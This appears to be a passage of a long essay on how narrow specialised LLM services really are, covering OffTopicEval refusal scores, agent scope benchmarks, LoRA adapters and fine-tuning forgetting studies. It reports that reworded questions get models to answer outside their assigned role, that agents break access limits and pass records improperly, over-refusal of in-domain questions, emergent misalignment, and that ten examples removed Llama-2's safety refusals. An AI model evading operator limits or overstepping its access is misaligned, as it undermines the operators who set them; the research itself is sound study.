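| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
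| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 | 79.90 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |

Qwen-3 235B and Mistral 24B have almost the same score but opposite weaknesses. Qwen refused nearly every plain out-of-domain question and hardly any in-domain ones, but it answered most of the reworded out-of-domain questions. Mistral answered far fewer of the reworded questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the in-domain ones. A company choosing between them would learn little from the scores alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the most unusual results. It refused most of the reworded questions and answered most of the plain ones, although rewording should make an out-of-domain question harder to recognise.

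Rewording the questions raised the average failure rate of three of the large open-weight models (Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B) from 12.24% to 82.96%. The paper's introduction gives 70.72% for reworded questions, which matches the increase in percentage points rather than the failure rate.

This matters for domain specificity because a chemistry question is still about chemistry when it is phrased in banking language. If a model refuses the plain version but answers the reworded one, the prompt has restricted the wording of questions more than their subject.

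Some of the apparent failures may be reasonable answers, because rewording may have brought the question into the service's domain. A bank's assistant might reasonably work out a percentage for a customer who describes it as interest, just as the contract reviewer sometimes has to consider insulin. But Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.19% of the reworded questions while accepting 94.76% of the in-domain ones, so a model can tell the two kinds apart in nearly all cases.

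Larger models usually did better, though not always. The Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights scored 30.78 and 17.40, while the one with 8 billion scored 79.28, slightly more than the one with 235 billion. Lei and colleagues conclude that writing out their reasoning before answering makes models worse at refusing, perhaps because it helps them justify accepting a disguised question. But of the seven Qwen-3 sizes they tested with and without reasoning, only five scored lower with it. The models with 4 and 30 billion weights scored much higher, and the larger of the two rose from 65.10 to 88.64.

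A model can also become less likely to refuse within a single conversation. Llama-3.3 70B, acting as a human resources assistant, normally refused 99.60% of the plain out-of-domain questions, but only 52.99% after it had answered one reworded question. Mistral 24B kept refusing the plain questions, but its refusal rate for reworded ones fell from 92.92% to 29.17%. If domain specificity required limits as permanent as those Fodor demanded for encapsulation, a limit that weakens after one answered question would hardly count.

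### Reminding the model of its role

Lei and colleagues tried two simple remedies, each adding a sentence or two after the customer's question. In one, they tell the model to disregard the preceding text, go back to its system prompt and then respond. In the other, they tell it to rewrite the question in its shortest form before responding, which should remove any disguise.

The first remedy, a reminder of the model's role, raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 53.92 to 94.99 and its refusal rate on reworded questions from 4.21% to 85.43%. The second, the rewriting, raised the score to 77.25. Qwen-3 30B's score rose from 65.10 to 91.86 with the reminder and to 83.20 with the rewriting. GPT-5 had less room to improve and gained about three points from either remedy.

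The added sentences contain no facts about any subject and don't change the weights, so Llama's knowledge of chemistry was the same before and after the reminder. Yet with the reminder, it refused about twenty times as many of the reworded questions. This is a clear case of a service becoming narrower while the mechanism inside it stays the same.

The remedies sometimes made models refuse in-domain questions. With the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused every plain out-of-domain question and 93.81% of the reworded ones, but its acceptance of in-domain questions fell from 96.67% to 56.57%, and its score fell by more than eight points. Gemma-3 27B got worse with both remedies in English. In Chinese, Mistral 24B with the reminder accepted only 30.48% of in-domain questions. An operator who added the reminder without checking its effect on ordinary customers could end up with an assistant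 that stayed within its domain mainly because it refused most questions, including those it was meant to answer.

### Tests from 2026

Developers have released newer models than those OffTopicEval tested. Much of the testing in 2026 concerns agents, which use software tools over many steps. The limits in these tests apply more to what an agent does than to the subjects it discusses, so the rates are not comparable with those above, but the tests separate ability from restraint more carefully.

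*ScopeBench* (2026) used 30 security tasks, each with and without a stated boundary. The unrestricted version shows whether an agent can do the task, and the restricted version shows whether it stays inside the boundary when crossing it would help. Raw capability ranged from 12.2% to 81.1% across the models. Automatic checks found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of the restricted runs. A judge that could see the whole record of each run found 331 more, which raised the range to between 13.3% and 65.6%. A model's capability did not predict how well it stayed inside the boundary.

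These rates look much worse than the closed models' results on OffTopicEval, but they are poor evidence that models have become less obedient, because the boundary in ScopeBench makes the agent's goal harder to reach. Answering a chemistry question does not help a bank's assistant with its task.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) matches tasks more closely, using sets of four that share the same tools and much the same wording. The tasks in each set differ only in the facts that make an action authorised or forbidden. If an agent performs the authorised action but declines the forbidden one, incompetence does not explain the refusal. The design also reveals when agents refuse work they are allowed to do, which was Mistral's weakness.

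A service may also give a good answer but break its access rules while producing it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a method that examines every step an agent takes, and applied it to 210 tasks in eight fields, including healthcare, finance and legal compliance. Each agent had a role that limited which tools and records it could use. Agents that finished their tasks did not reliably keep to those limits, and violations accumulated as runs grew longer. Many violations involved records outside the agent's role or information that one agent passed improperly to another. If the contract reviewer opened patients' files while preparing a sound comment about a lease, a test that scored only the comment would not detect this.

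More capable models don't necessarily keep to scope better. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested when agents apply a "skill", a package of instructions for one kind of task, and included 53 tasks where the available skill was the wrong one. The models differed on only nine of these, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 accounted for most of the wrong uses on those nine. All the models left the skill alone when the task contained an obvious clue, such as the name of a different software framework, much as models easily handled the plain questions in OffTopicEval.

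Wording still makes current models difficult to test. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), which is about harmful requests, uses a refusal by Claude Opus 4.8 to illustrate that a model that behaves as expected on one wording may not do so on another. It proposes generating many variations of a request and comparing the responses. Judging responses is also difficult. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) reconstructed companies' chatbots together with their policies and found that even strong annotators had trouble deciding whether a reply complied when several policies applied at once. Its estimates of the error rate also varied with the family of model used as the judge.

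### Refusing and being unable

If a contract-review service correctly explains how to treat a rash, that one answer proves it has the capability. A refusal is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the model may know the answer but be following its prompt, its training may have made it cautious about medicine in general, or it may have misread the question.

Developers deliberately make services refuse some questions that the underlying model can answer. Anthropic's published description of how it wants its Claude models to behave allows companies to restrict Claude to their core use. In one of its examples, an airline's system prompt forbids discussion of current weather. Anthropic wants Claude to comply and tell the customer that it can't discuss the weather, as a new employee would after guessing that the airline didn't want to seem to be predicting delays. An outsider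 would be wrong to conclude from the refusal that the model knew nothing about weather.

OffTopicEval counts refusals, not correct answers, so a model that accepted a chemistry question and got it wrong would lose as many points as one that got it right. Answers are evidence of knowledge only if they are right. Because MMLU questions have four options, guessing alone gets about a quarter of them right, and a model would have to do well above that to show knowledge. OffTopicEval therefore measures restraint well but measures what the models can do only indirectly.

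An assistant can even fail to refuse a request it can't fulfil. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that received ten requests outside its scope, including one to design a metal-organic framework, a porous material built from metal and carbon compounds. The agent seldom recognised that the requests were out of scope. In at least two cases it produced an error message instead of a design, and the language model grading it still gave the messages high marks for clarity. These messages are no evidence that the agent could design the material, although it would look broad by OffTopicEval's standard because it didn't decline.

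To show that a model lacks a capability, an investigator has to rule out other explanations for a refusal by removing the restrictive prompt, trying many wordings and perhaps supplying worked examples. If the model still fails, inability becomes the more likely explanation, though a better prompt might still succeed. Further training can also hide a capability without removing it, and testing the finished service can't by itself show which has happened.

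A defender of narrow services could accept all this but reply that Fodor's definition concerns the questions a device provides answers for. Questions the service reliably refuses don't count, even if the underlying model could answer them. This seems right about the service. Gemini 2.5 Pro let through 0.10% of the plain out-of-domain questions, or about three of the 3,351 for a typical assistant, and about 27 of the reworded ones. For nearly every customer, such an assistant answers questions in one domain.

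A refusal rate on a fixed set of questions is an average, but a determined customer can keep looking for a wording that works. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. Lei and colleagues showed that this is a practical worry by further rewording requests to get ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer programming questions outside their assigned roles. They regard a high score on their test as necessary but not sufficient for safe use. The subjects of the questions that get through also matter. A service whose lapses all concern arithmetic covers one extra subject, while one whose lapses are spread across history, law and medicine covers many, even if it seldom answers questions on any of them.

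The defender has a stronger case if the service uses a filter outside the model. A filter limits the inputs, which are one of the three factors that can tie a mechanism to a domain, whereas a refusal limits only the outputs. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Before the assistant searches its documents, a separate step classifies the message by topic. It lets through questions about submissions, data formats and methods in structural biology, and blocks sales pitches, job applications and spam.

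That filtering step is itself a call to a language model, so wording that fools the assistant might fool the filter too. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing filters on their own and then together with the model, using new prompts from time to time because a fixed set becomes outdated. A rigid output form, such as the contract reviewer's clause numbers and risk ratings, doesn't have the same weakness, because a working Python script won't fit in it however the request is worded.

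## How much information specialising adds to a shared model

Tests with out-of-domain questions show what a service will answer, but not where its skill in its own domain comes from. A fine-tuned contract reviewer's skill may come from the extra training or from the base model. One way to find out is to measure how much information the company had to add. If a few hundred bytes are enough for a difficult task, most of the skill probably comes from the base model, which the contract reviewer shares with the symptom checker.

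### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means training a model to respond as a helpful assistant. If it was right, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training, so they collected 1,000 varied prompts with answers in a consistent style. Other researchers later supported the idea by showing that this training needs to change very few weights, or that a good prompt can replace it. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes the hypothesis as a dominant view. But nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so it was hard to say whether all this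 evidence supported the same claim.

### Task complexity

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vague terms with the length of a computer program. It defines a task, T, as a set of possible questions and answers, how often each question comes up, and a rule for scoring the answers. For school maths problems, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A program's score is its average over the questions, and δ (delta) is a target score, such as 90%.

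The complexity of the task, C(T at δ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ. The program has to contain everything it uses, so a program for maths word problems would presumably be very long, since it would need some information about English as well as arithmetic.

Now let the program use a language model free of charge. The symbol θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, written as one long string of bits, and C(T at δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ with access to them. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model holds about the task:

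I(T at δ; θ) = C(T at δ) − C(T at δ | θ)

Suppose a self-contained program needed at least 10 gigabytes to review leases to a given standard, but one megabyte was enough for a program that could use the shared model. The model would then hold all but one megabyte of the information the task requires.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that many useful tasks are complex without the model and simple with it. Both conditions matter, because a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers takes a few lines with or without a language model, so its shortness would not be evidence of what information the model contained.

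No general method can calculate either length. Task complexity extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which mathematicians have proved uncomputable. Researchers can instead write a program, measure its length and its score, and conclude that the true complexity at that score is no greater than that length. This works for C(T at δ | θ), but Vergara-Browne and colleagues had no good way to estimate C(T at δ), so they never quantified the information itself. That information can't be much more than the length of the compressed weights, because a program could always include the whole model.

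### How short the programs were

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. The three tasks were GSM8K, which contains school maths word problems, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey simple rules such as using no commas. BLEU scored the translations by comparing each one with a reference version.

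They wrote three kinds of program. A data program contains compressed training examples, which it unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model before answering any questions. An adapter program contains added weights that the researchers have already trained. A prompt program leaves the weights unchanged and places a few worked examples before each question. Prompt programs generally did best at the shortest lengths, data programs at medium lengths, and adapter programs at the longest.

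| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | School maths | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | School maths | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3 7B | School maths | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3 7B | Following rules | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |
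| SmolLM3 3B | School maths | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

Without help, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the maths problems. A program of 545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. Raising it another six points took a program about 275 times as long, and longer programs brought no substantial improvement.

Olmo3 32B's weights take up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, roughly 420,000 times as much as the 151-kilobyte program. If a contract reviewer and a symptom checker each added this little to the same model, they would share almost all their stored information. But the ratio exaggerates how much of the maths skill was already in the model, since most of those 64 gigabytes presumably have little to do with school maths. It would be fairer to compare the program with the shortest one that solves the problems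 without any model, but nobody has found that.

The closest available evidence comes from a control experiment in which Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to an Olmo3 7B with random weights. The best maths score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. So the programs couldn't supply the skill by themselves, at least at the lengths tested.

The true complexity for SmolLM3 is probably far below the 6.2 gigabytes in the table, which makes that figure weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. 6.2 gigabytes is about the size of the whole model, so a program of that length can store a complete retrained copy. In principle, a program could contain the training data and repeat the training instead, and the whole maths data set came to only about 30 million bits.

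Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pretrained models with post-trained ones, which the developers had trained further to act as assistants. SmolLM3's best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. The programs became much shorter, and for the post-trained models, lengthening them beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference.

Part of this effect may come from the developers' choice of data, because the post-training of both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included the training material for these tests. Post-training also used a lot of text, about 150 gigabytes for SmolLM3. After it, the weights contained information that a program would otherwise have had to supply. When a company adapts a post-trained model to contracts with a page of instructions, the page may be short partly because the developer had already trained the model on similar work.

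### The arithmetic of low-rank adapters

The most common kind of adapter is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and d columns. Full fine-tuning can change all d² of its numbers. A low-rank adapter leaves them fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and γ is a fixed scaling number. The product BA is a full d by d grid, but the company has to store only the 2dr numbers in B and A. The company chooses r, the rank, and usually keeps it small. For d = 4096 and r = 8, the sums are:

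numbers in W = 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216

numbers in the adapter = 2 × 4096 × 8 = 65,536

The adapter is 1/256 the size of W, or about 0.4%. The tradeoff is that training can't adjust each weight independently, because every row of BA is a weighted sum of the same eight rows.

An adapter can store a lot of information even though it is small compared with the model it modifies. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random sequences, which a model can reproduce only by memorising them. The adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits for each number they contained. A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights contains about 40 million numbers, so at 2 bits each it could store about 10 megabytes. A novel is roughly half a megabyte of plain text, so a law firm could fit many of its standard clauses into such an adapter.

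Training methods differ in how much of that room they fill. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes in the training data and found that supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of their information, while reinforcement learning stored none. The model rarely guessed a code correctly, so there was almost nothing to reward. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore add new information, like a new book on the shelves in Samuels's library model, whereas reinforcement learning tends to strengthen what the AI model already produces.

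*LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that low-rank adapters did as well as full fine-tuning on data sets of the size that developers typically use after pretraining, but fell behind when the data exceeded their capacity. Baseten (2025), a company that runs models for other businesses, saw the same pattern with a clinical scribe. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning up to 30,000 examples, the largest set Baseten tried, but ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind by then. Such a service does seem to learn something from thousands of examples, since otherwise the smallest adapters wouldn't reach their capacity.

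### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made adapters far smaller than an ordinary LoRA. Their method finds the strongest patterns already in each weight matrix, mixes them in fixed random ways, and trains only a few numbers that set the strength of each mixture. All the layers can share those numbers. Training 13 of them (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning brought Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to about 91% on GSM8K.

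The size of this improvement is unclear because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text but 88.2% in a table, where 76.0% belongs to a smaller model. The gain was either about 15 points or fewer than four. Results on harder problems are easier to interpret. Across six maths tests, including GSM8K, an adapter of 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. Full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%, so the adapter achieved about two-thirds of that gain.

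Twenty-six bytes can hardly hold a method for solving maths problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training changed the style of the answers, perhaps by making them longer, which gives a model more room to work through a problem. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers scored only 83% on GSM8K.

Other models respond much less. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with several families of models and also tried a search method that tests different settings directly. Adjusting a single number with that search raised the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, by 5.8 points. On Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size, adapters with up to four numbers added at most 1.9 points. Even for Qwen, an adapter with 256 numbers gained 16.9 points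 under reinforcement learning, compared with 28.5 for one with 81 million.

Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in some of its maths experiments because their pretraining data is known to improve their maths, which makes it hard to tell what later training adds. The most extreme results may therefore depend on unusually thorough earlier training. They also all concern maths, so they don't show that 13 numbers would be enough to turn a general model into a good contract reviewer.

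### Many services on one loaded model

Low-rank adapters also let a provider run many specialised services without loading a separate model for each. For an input x, a layer calculates Wx + γBAx. All the services share W, and only the small second term uses weights specific to each service. A server can therefore run requests for different services through the base model together and add the right correction to each.

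*S-LoRA* (2023) introduced a system that can serve thousands of adapters from one machine. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that offered 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B from a single graphics processor, loading each adapter when a request for it arrived. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), cloud companies now run hundreds of adapters on clusters of servers. An adapter is usually about 1% of the model's size. In that paper's example, each adapter takes up 2 gigabytes, so five hundred take up a terabyte.

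On such a server, the same loaded weights can process one service's question about a lease and another's question about a fever at the same time. The two services then share a single copy of the model in one machine's memory, as well as a design and a common ancestor.

### The case against superficiality

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out that good performance often takes much more training than good style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. Accuracy rose roughly as a power law, with each doubling of the data multiplying the score by about the same factor. Formatting mistakes largely disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew.

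The researchers also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 general examples from *LIMA* and another on 1,000 maths examples. The general copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K maths problems and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged which answers were better, it preferred the general copy's 84.4% of the time. A law firm could similarly choose the less accurate of two contract reviewers if it judged them by how professional their reports looked.

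Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. That seems right about the original version, which emphasised format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their version includes the target score, δ, and allows the last few points to require a lot of information. The two sets of results are compatible. A thousand maths examples provide much more teaching than a typical prompt, but very little compared with several terabytes of pretraining text, and the maths copy still failed more than half the problems.

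Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, objected that earlier studies had shown only that superficial methods work to some degree. They counted knowledge as superficial if a model could gain it by retraining just its output layer, the last step before it chooses a word, and found that reasoning tasks needed deeper changes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried retraining just the output layer of Olmo3 7B and got programs that were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason why a superficial change must be in the last layer. For domain specificity, however, where a change is made could matter as much as its length, because a short addition might still alter the processing in every layer.

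### What the size of an addition leaves out

The measured lengths depend on what the researchers chose to count. They exclude Python and its software libraries, which every program used, and the work of finding each program. Only the finished adapter counts towards the length, so an adapter may be small even when training it took hundreds of thousands of examples.

How much information specialising adds also depends on the task. Pretraining text thoroughly covers what school maths, translation and rule-following require. It does not contain a firm's private policies or the names of a clinic's doctors, so no prompt can recover them from the weights. Tan and colleagues' random codes are the clearest example, since an eight-digit number takes about 26 bits to store however capable the model is. Much of what distinguishes one real service from another could be information of this kind, and a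 company may keep it in a document store instead of the weights.

The size of an addition is also a poor guide to how much it changes behaviour. Lei and colleagues added a reminder of only a sentence or two to their prompts, and it sharply changed what some models refused. Narrow changes to the weights can also have wide effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models with narrow fine-tuning in medicine, finance or sport gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts from other domains. Two changes with similar results can still differ inside the model. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that adapters and full fine-tuning alter the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways.

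The size of what specialising adds to a model doesn't show which abilities have become harder to reach. An operator can unload a separate adapter to get the original model back, but can't undo full fine-tuning this way, so experiments are needed to find out whether a fully fine-tuned copy keeps its old abilities. Task complexity could help if researchers started from the specialised copy's own weights and looked for the shortest program that restored its medical answers. If a sentence was enough, the contract reviewer would still have much of its medical ability, but if it took gigabytes, most of that ability might be gone.

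## Fine-tuning experiments on what a specialised copy keeps and loses

If a model fine-tuned to review contracts answers medical questions badly, it may have lost its medical knowledge, or it may have kept the knowledge but stopped using it. Only in the first case has the training made the model itself narrower. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found the second case in a series of small experiments, reported in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They called what fine-tuning had added a "wrapper", a thin transformation on top of an old capability that makes the capability appear changed or lost.

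### The wrapper experiments

Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning in models whose skills they had chosen themselves, because nobody has a full list of what a commercial model can do before fine-tuning. They trained a small language model on strings of letters, with tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples were about the letter a. They then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps to count only b's.

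In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the number of b's right by counting the a's, which it already knew how to do, and adding one. A model that does this still uses its old skill, with the addition as a wrapper around it, but now gives the wrong answer when asked for the number of a's.

To check whether the old skill had survived, Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons, or single units, whose removal would most improve the counting of a's. When the fine-tuning had used small weight adjustments, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and worsened the new one. Removing a few neurons can hardly teach a network to count, so the old skill must have survived. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one quantity from a network's internal activity. In most versions, it could still read the number of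 a's from the fine-tuned model about as well as from the original. It did worse when the fine-tuning had used larger adjustments and the model had seen few b's in pretraining.

The third method was to retrain the model on its old task and time the recovery. The model counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps if its pretraining had included plenty of b's, but took about 3,000 steps if it had included very few. A comparison model with no earlier training on the task took 4,500 steps to learn it, so recovery in 3,000 steps is a much weaker sign that the skill survived than recovery in 100.

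Jain and colleagues fine-tuned slightly more realistic models, which write short children's stories, to stop writing plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of the stories still had a twist, and 30 steps of retraining raised that to 56%. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%, and the same 30 steps raised it to 31%. Some of the apparent revival was therefore ordinary learning, but the control learned more slowly and had reached only 44% after 300 steps.

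### Training on real domains

Large models can lose a great deal of general ability when a developer trains all their weights on one or two professions. In *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) trained two models with 8 billion weights on 393,000 legal and 393,000 biomedical examples. They then tested the models on the two professions and on ten general tests of common sense, reading and school science. The table gives average scores.

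| Model | Training | General | Biomedical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.79 | 66.18 | 60.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All weights | 51.60 | 50.69 | 53.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank adapters | 66.33 | 64.50 | 66.14 |
| Qwen-3-8B | None | 67.99 | 71.17 | 66.39 |
| Qwen-3-8B | All weights | 64.97 | 69.55 | 69.11 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Low-rank adapters | 69.63 | 67.09 | 69.15 |

When training updated all of the models' weights, Llama lost 16 points on the general tests and Qwen lost three, although both were trained on the same data. Llama also got worse at medicine and law, the subjects of the training. Its legal average combines a large gain with two large losses. On CaseHOLD, where the model picks the correct summary of what a court decided, its score rose from 52.31 to 76.14. On general law questions it fell from 67.98 to 45.98, and on a test about European human rights cases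 from 60.60 to 39.52. A law firm that tested the model only on CaseHOLD would think the training had succeeded and miss the losses in other legal skills.

Low-rank adapters did much less damage here, but they can do a lot elsewhere. Hou and Wang (2026), in *When to Adapt*, trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B on 10,000 news articles that the model had to sort by topic. Its accuracy on news rose from 79.49% to 90.29%, and its scores on medical and science questions rose slightly too. But its average on twelve legal tasks fell from 71.91% to 44.67%. This was a single training run, so the size of the fall may be partly luck. When the weight adjustments were a tenth of the size, the model lost less on law, scoring 61.08%, but also gained less on news, scoring 86.96%.

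The service was much worse at law while the adapter was running, though unloading the adapter would restore the original legal ability. Hou and Wang built an alternative that adds its correction mainly where the text contains word sequences from the training data. With this alternative, the model scored 72.53% on law and 86.47% on news.

A clinic that checks only a model's average score can miss changes in its individual answers after fine-tuning. When Hou and Wang put their own news adapter on a smaller Qwen model, its accuracy on 4,183 medical questions barely moved, from 53.65% to 53.60%. But the model got about 159 questions wrong that it had got right before, and about 157 right that it had got wrong. Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because the questions have four options.

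*Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports a similar case in mathematics, in which fine-tuning lowered Qwen-2-7B's score on a set of competition problems from 46.2% to 39.7%. The model newly failed 9.1% of the problems, but its score fell by only 6.5 points, so it must also have newly solved about 2.6%. The paper attributes the fall to forgotten knowledge, then suggests that fine-tuning suppresses the model's ability to retrieve what it knows. The lower score is consistent with either explanation.

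### Lost knowledge or blocked access

Some scores are too low to be explained by lost knowledge. Hou and Wang also tried PiSSA, another kind of low-rank adapter, and trained it on 1,000 medical questions. The model's accuracy at sorting news into four topics then fell from 85.14% to zero. A model that had forgotten everything about news would still get about a quarter right by guessing. The zero suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in a form the test could accept, in which case the score doesn't show what it knew.

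In most cases the score is only lower, and it takes a specially designed experiment to tell the two explanations apart. For *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 of these people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

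To test whether the model still held the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero on the second half. It scored nearly 100% when retrained during those first 150 steps, and 96% when retrained at the end of the training on new people. The model had kept almost all the facts it seemed to have forgotten but could not retrieve them, which they call spurious forgetting.

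The method works because the facts are arbitrary. It would be much less convincing for a skill such as algebra, since practice on half of the problems would help with the other half even in a model that had never learned any. For the same reason, one of the results with a larger model is harder to interpret. Ten training examples reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted from 100% to zero, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. The original safety training may have survived, but refusing is also easy to learn from scratch. An investigator testing the contract reviewer's medical knowledge should therefore use facts that don't follow from one another, such as the standard doses of unrelated drugs.

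In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in which old facts came back without retraining on old material. They also used invented biographies, with answers such as home towns drawn from one set for people in group A and from another for people in group B. After a model had learned both groups, the researchers trained it on new people whose answers came only from B's set. Its recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined.

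Their explanation treats a fact as a link from a key, such as a person's name together with the word "hometown", to a value, such as Boston. Questions about home towns all look alike, so their keys have a part in common:

key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × part specific to this fact

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. When all the new answers come from one set of towns, the model's early mistakes push its weights in the same direction. Because the keys share a part, that push also moves every old fact, at a speed proportional to α. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model now favours the new towns over all of A's towns.

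Recovery depends on normalisation, a standard component that keeps the overall strength of the signal inside the network constant. If the shared push takes up most of that strength, little is left for the details that distinguish one person from another. Once the model has learned those details for the new people, the push interferes with them, and further training reduces it. The old facts then become readable again. Meanwhile, each new fact slightly disturbs individual old facts, and this damage accumulates.

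To test the explanation, Palit and colleagues split the change in the model's scores for possible answers into two parts:

change for one old fact = average change for all such facts + remainder

Subtracting the average removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. So the drop in accuracy combined a large loss of access to facts with a small loss of the facts themselves.

They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model with a billion weights that had been trained on real text. Its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before, when the new facts were about invented people, but it never recovered when they were about real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product hints at the manufacturer, so the shared push remains useful and training does not remove it.

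But most of the old facts were still in the model. The researchers removed the strongest single direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size restored none. The edit uses no old facts, so it can't have taught the model any. That makes it better evidence that the facts survived than a quick recovery through retraining would be. The edit also made the model worse at the new facts, but the edited model still knew more old facts than the unedited one had when it had learned the new facts equally well.

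These results support the main claim of the wrapper experiments but correct some of the detail. In OLMo, the old knowledge is hidden by a change along one direction in weight matrices throughout the network, rather than by a handful of neurons, and some knowledge is gradually lost. Contracts are more like products than like invented people, since a contract's type is a good guide to which clauses to expect. A contract reviewer's medical facts could therefore stay hidden however long its legal training continued. However, OLMo 2 1B is a single, fairly small model, and commercial services usually run on much larger ones.

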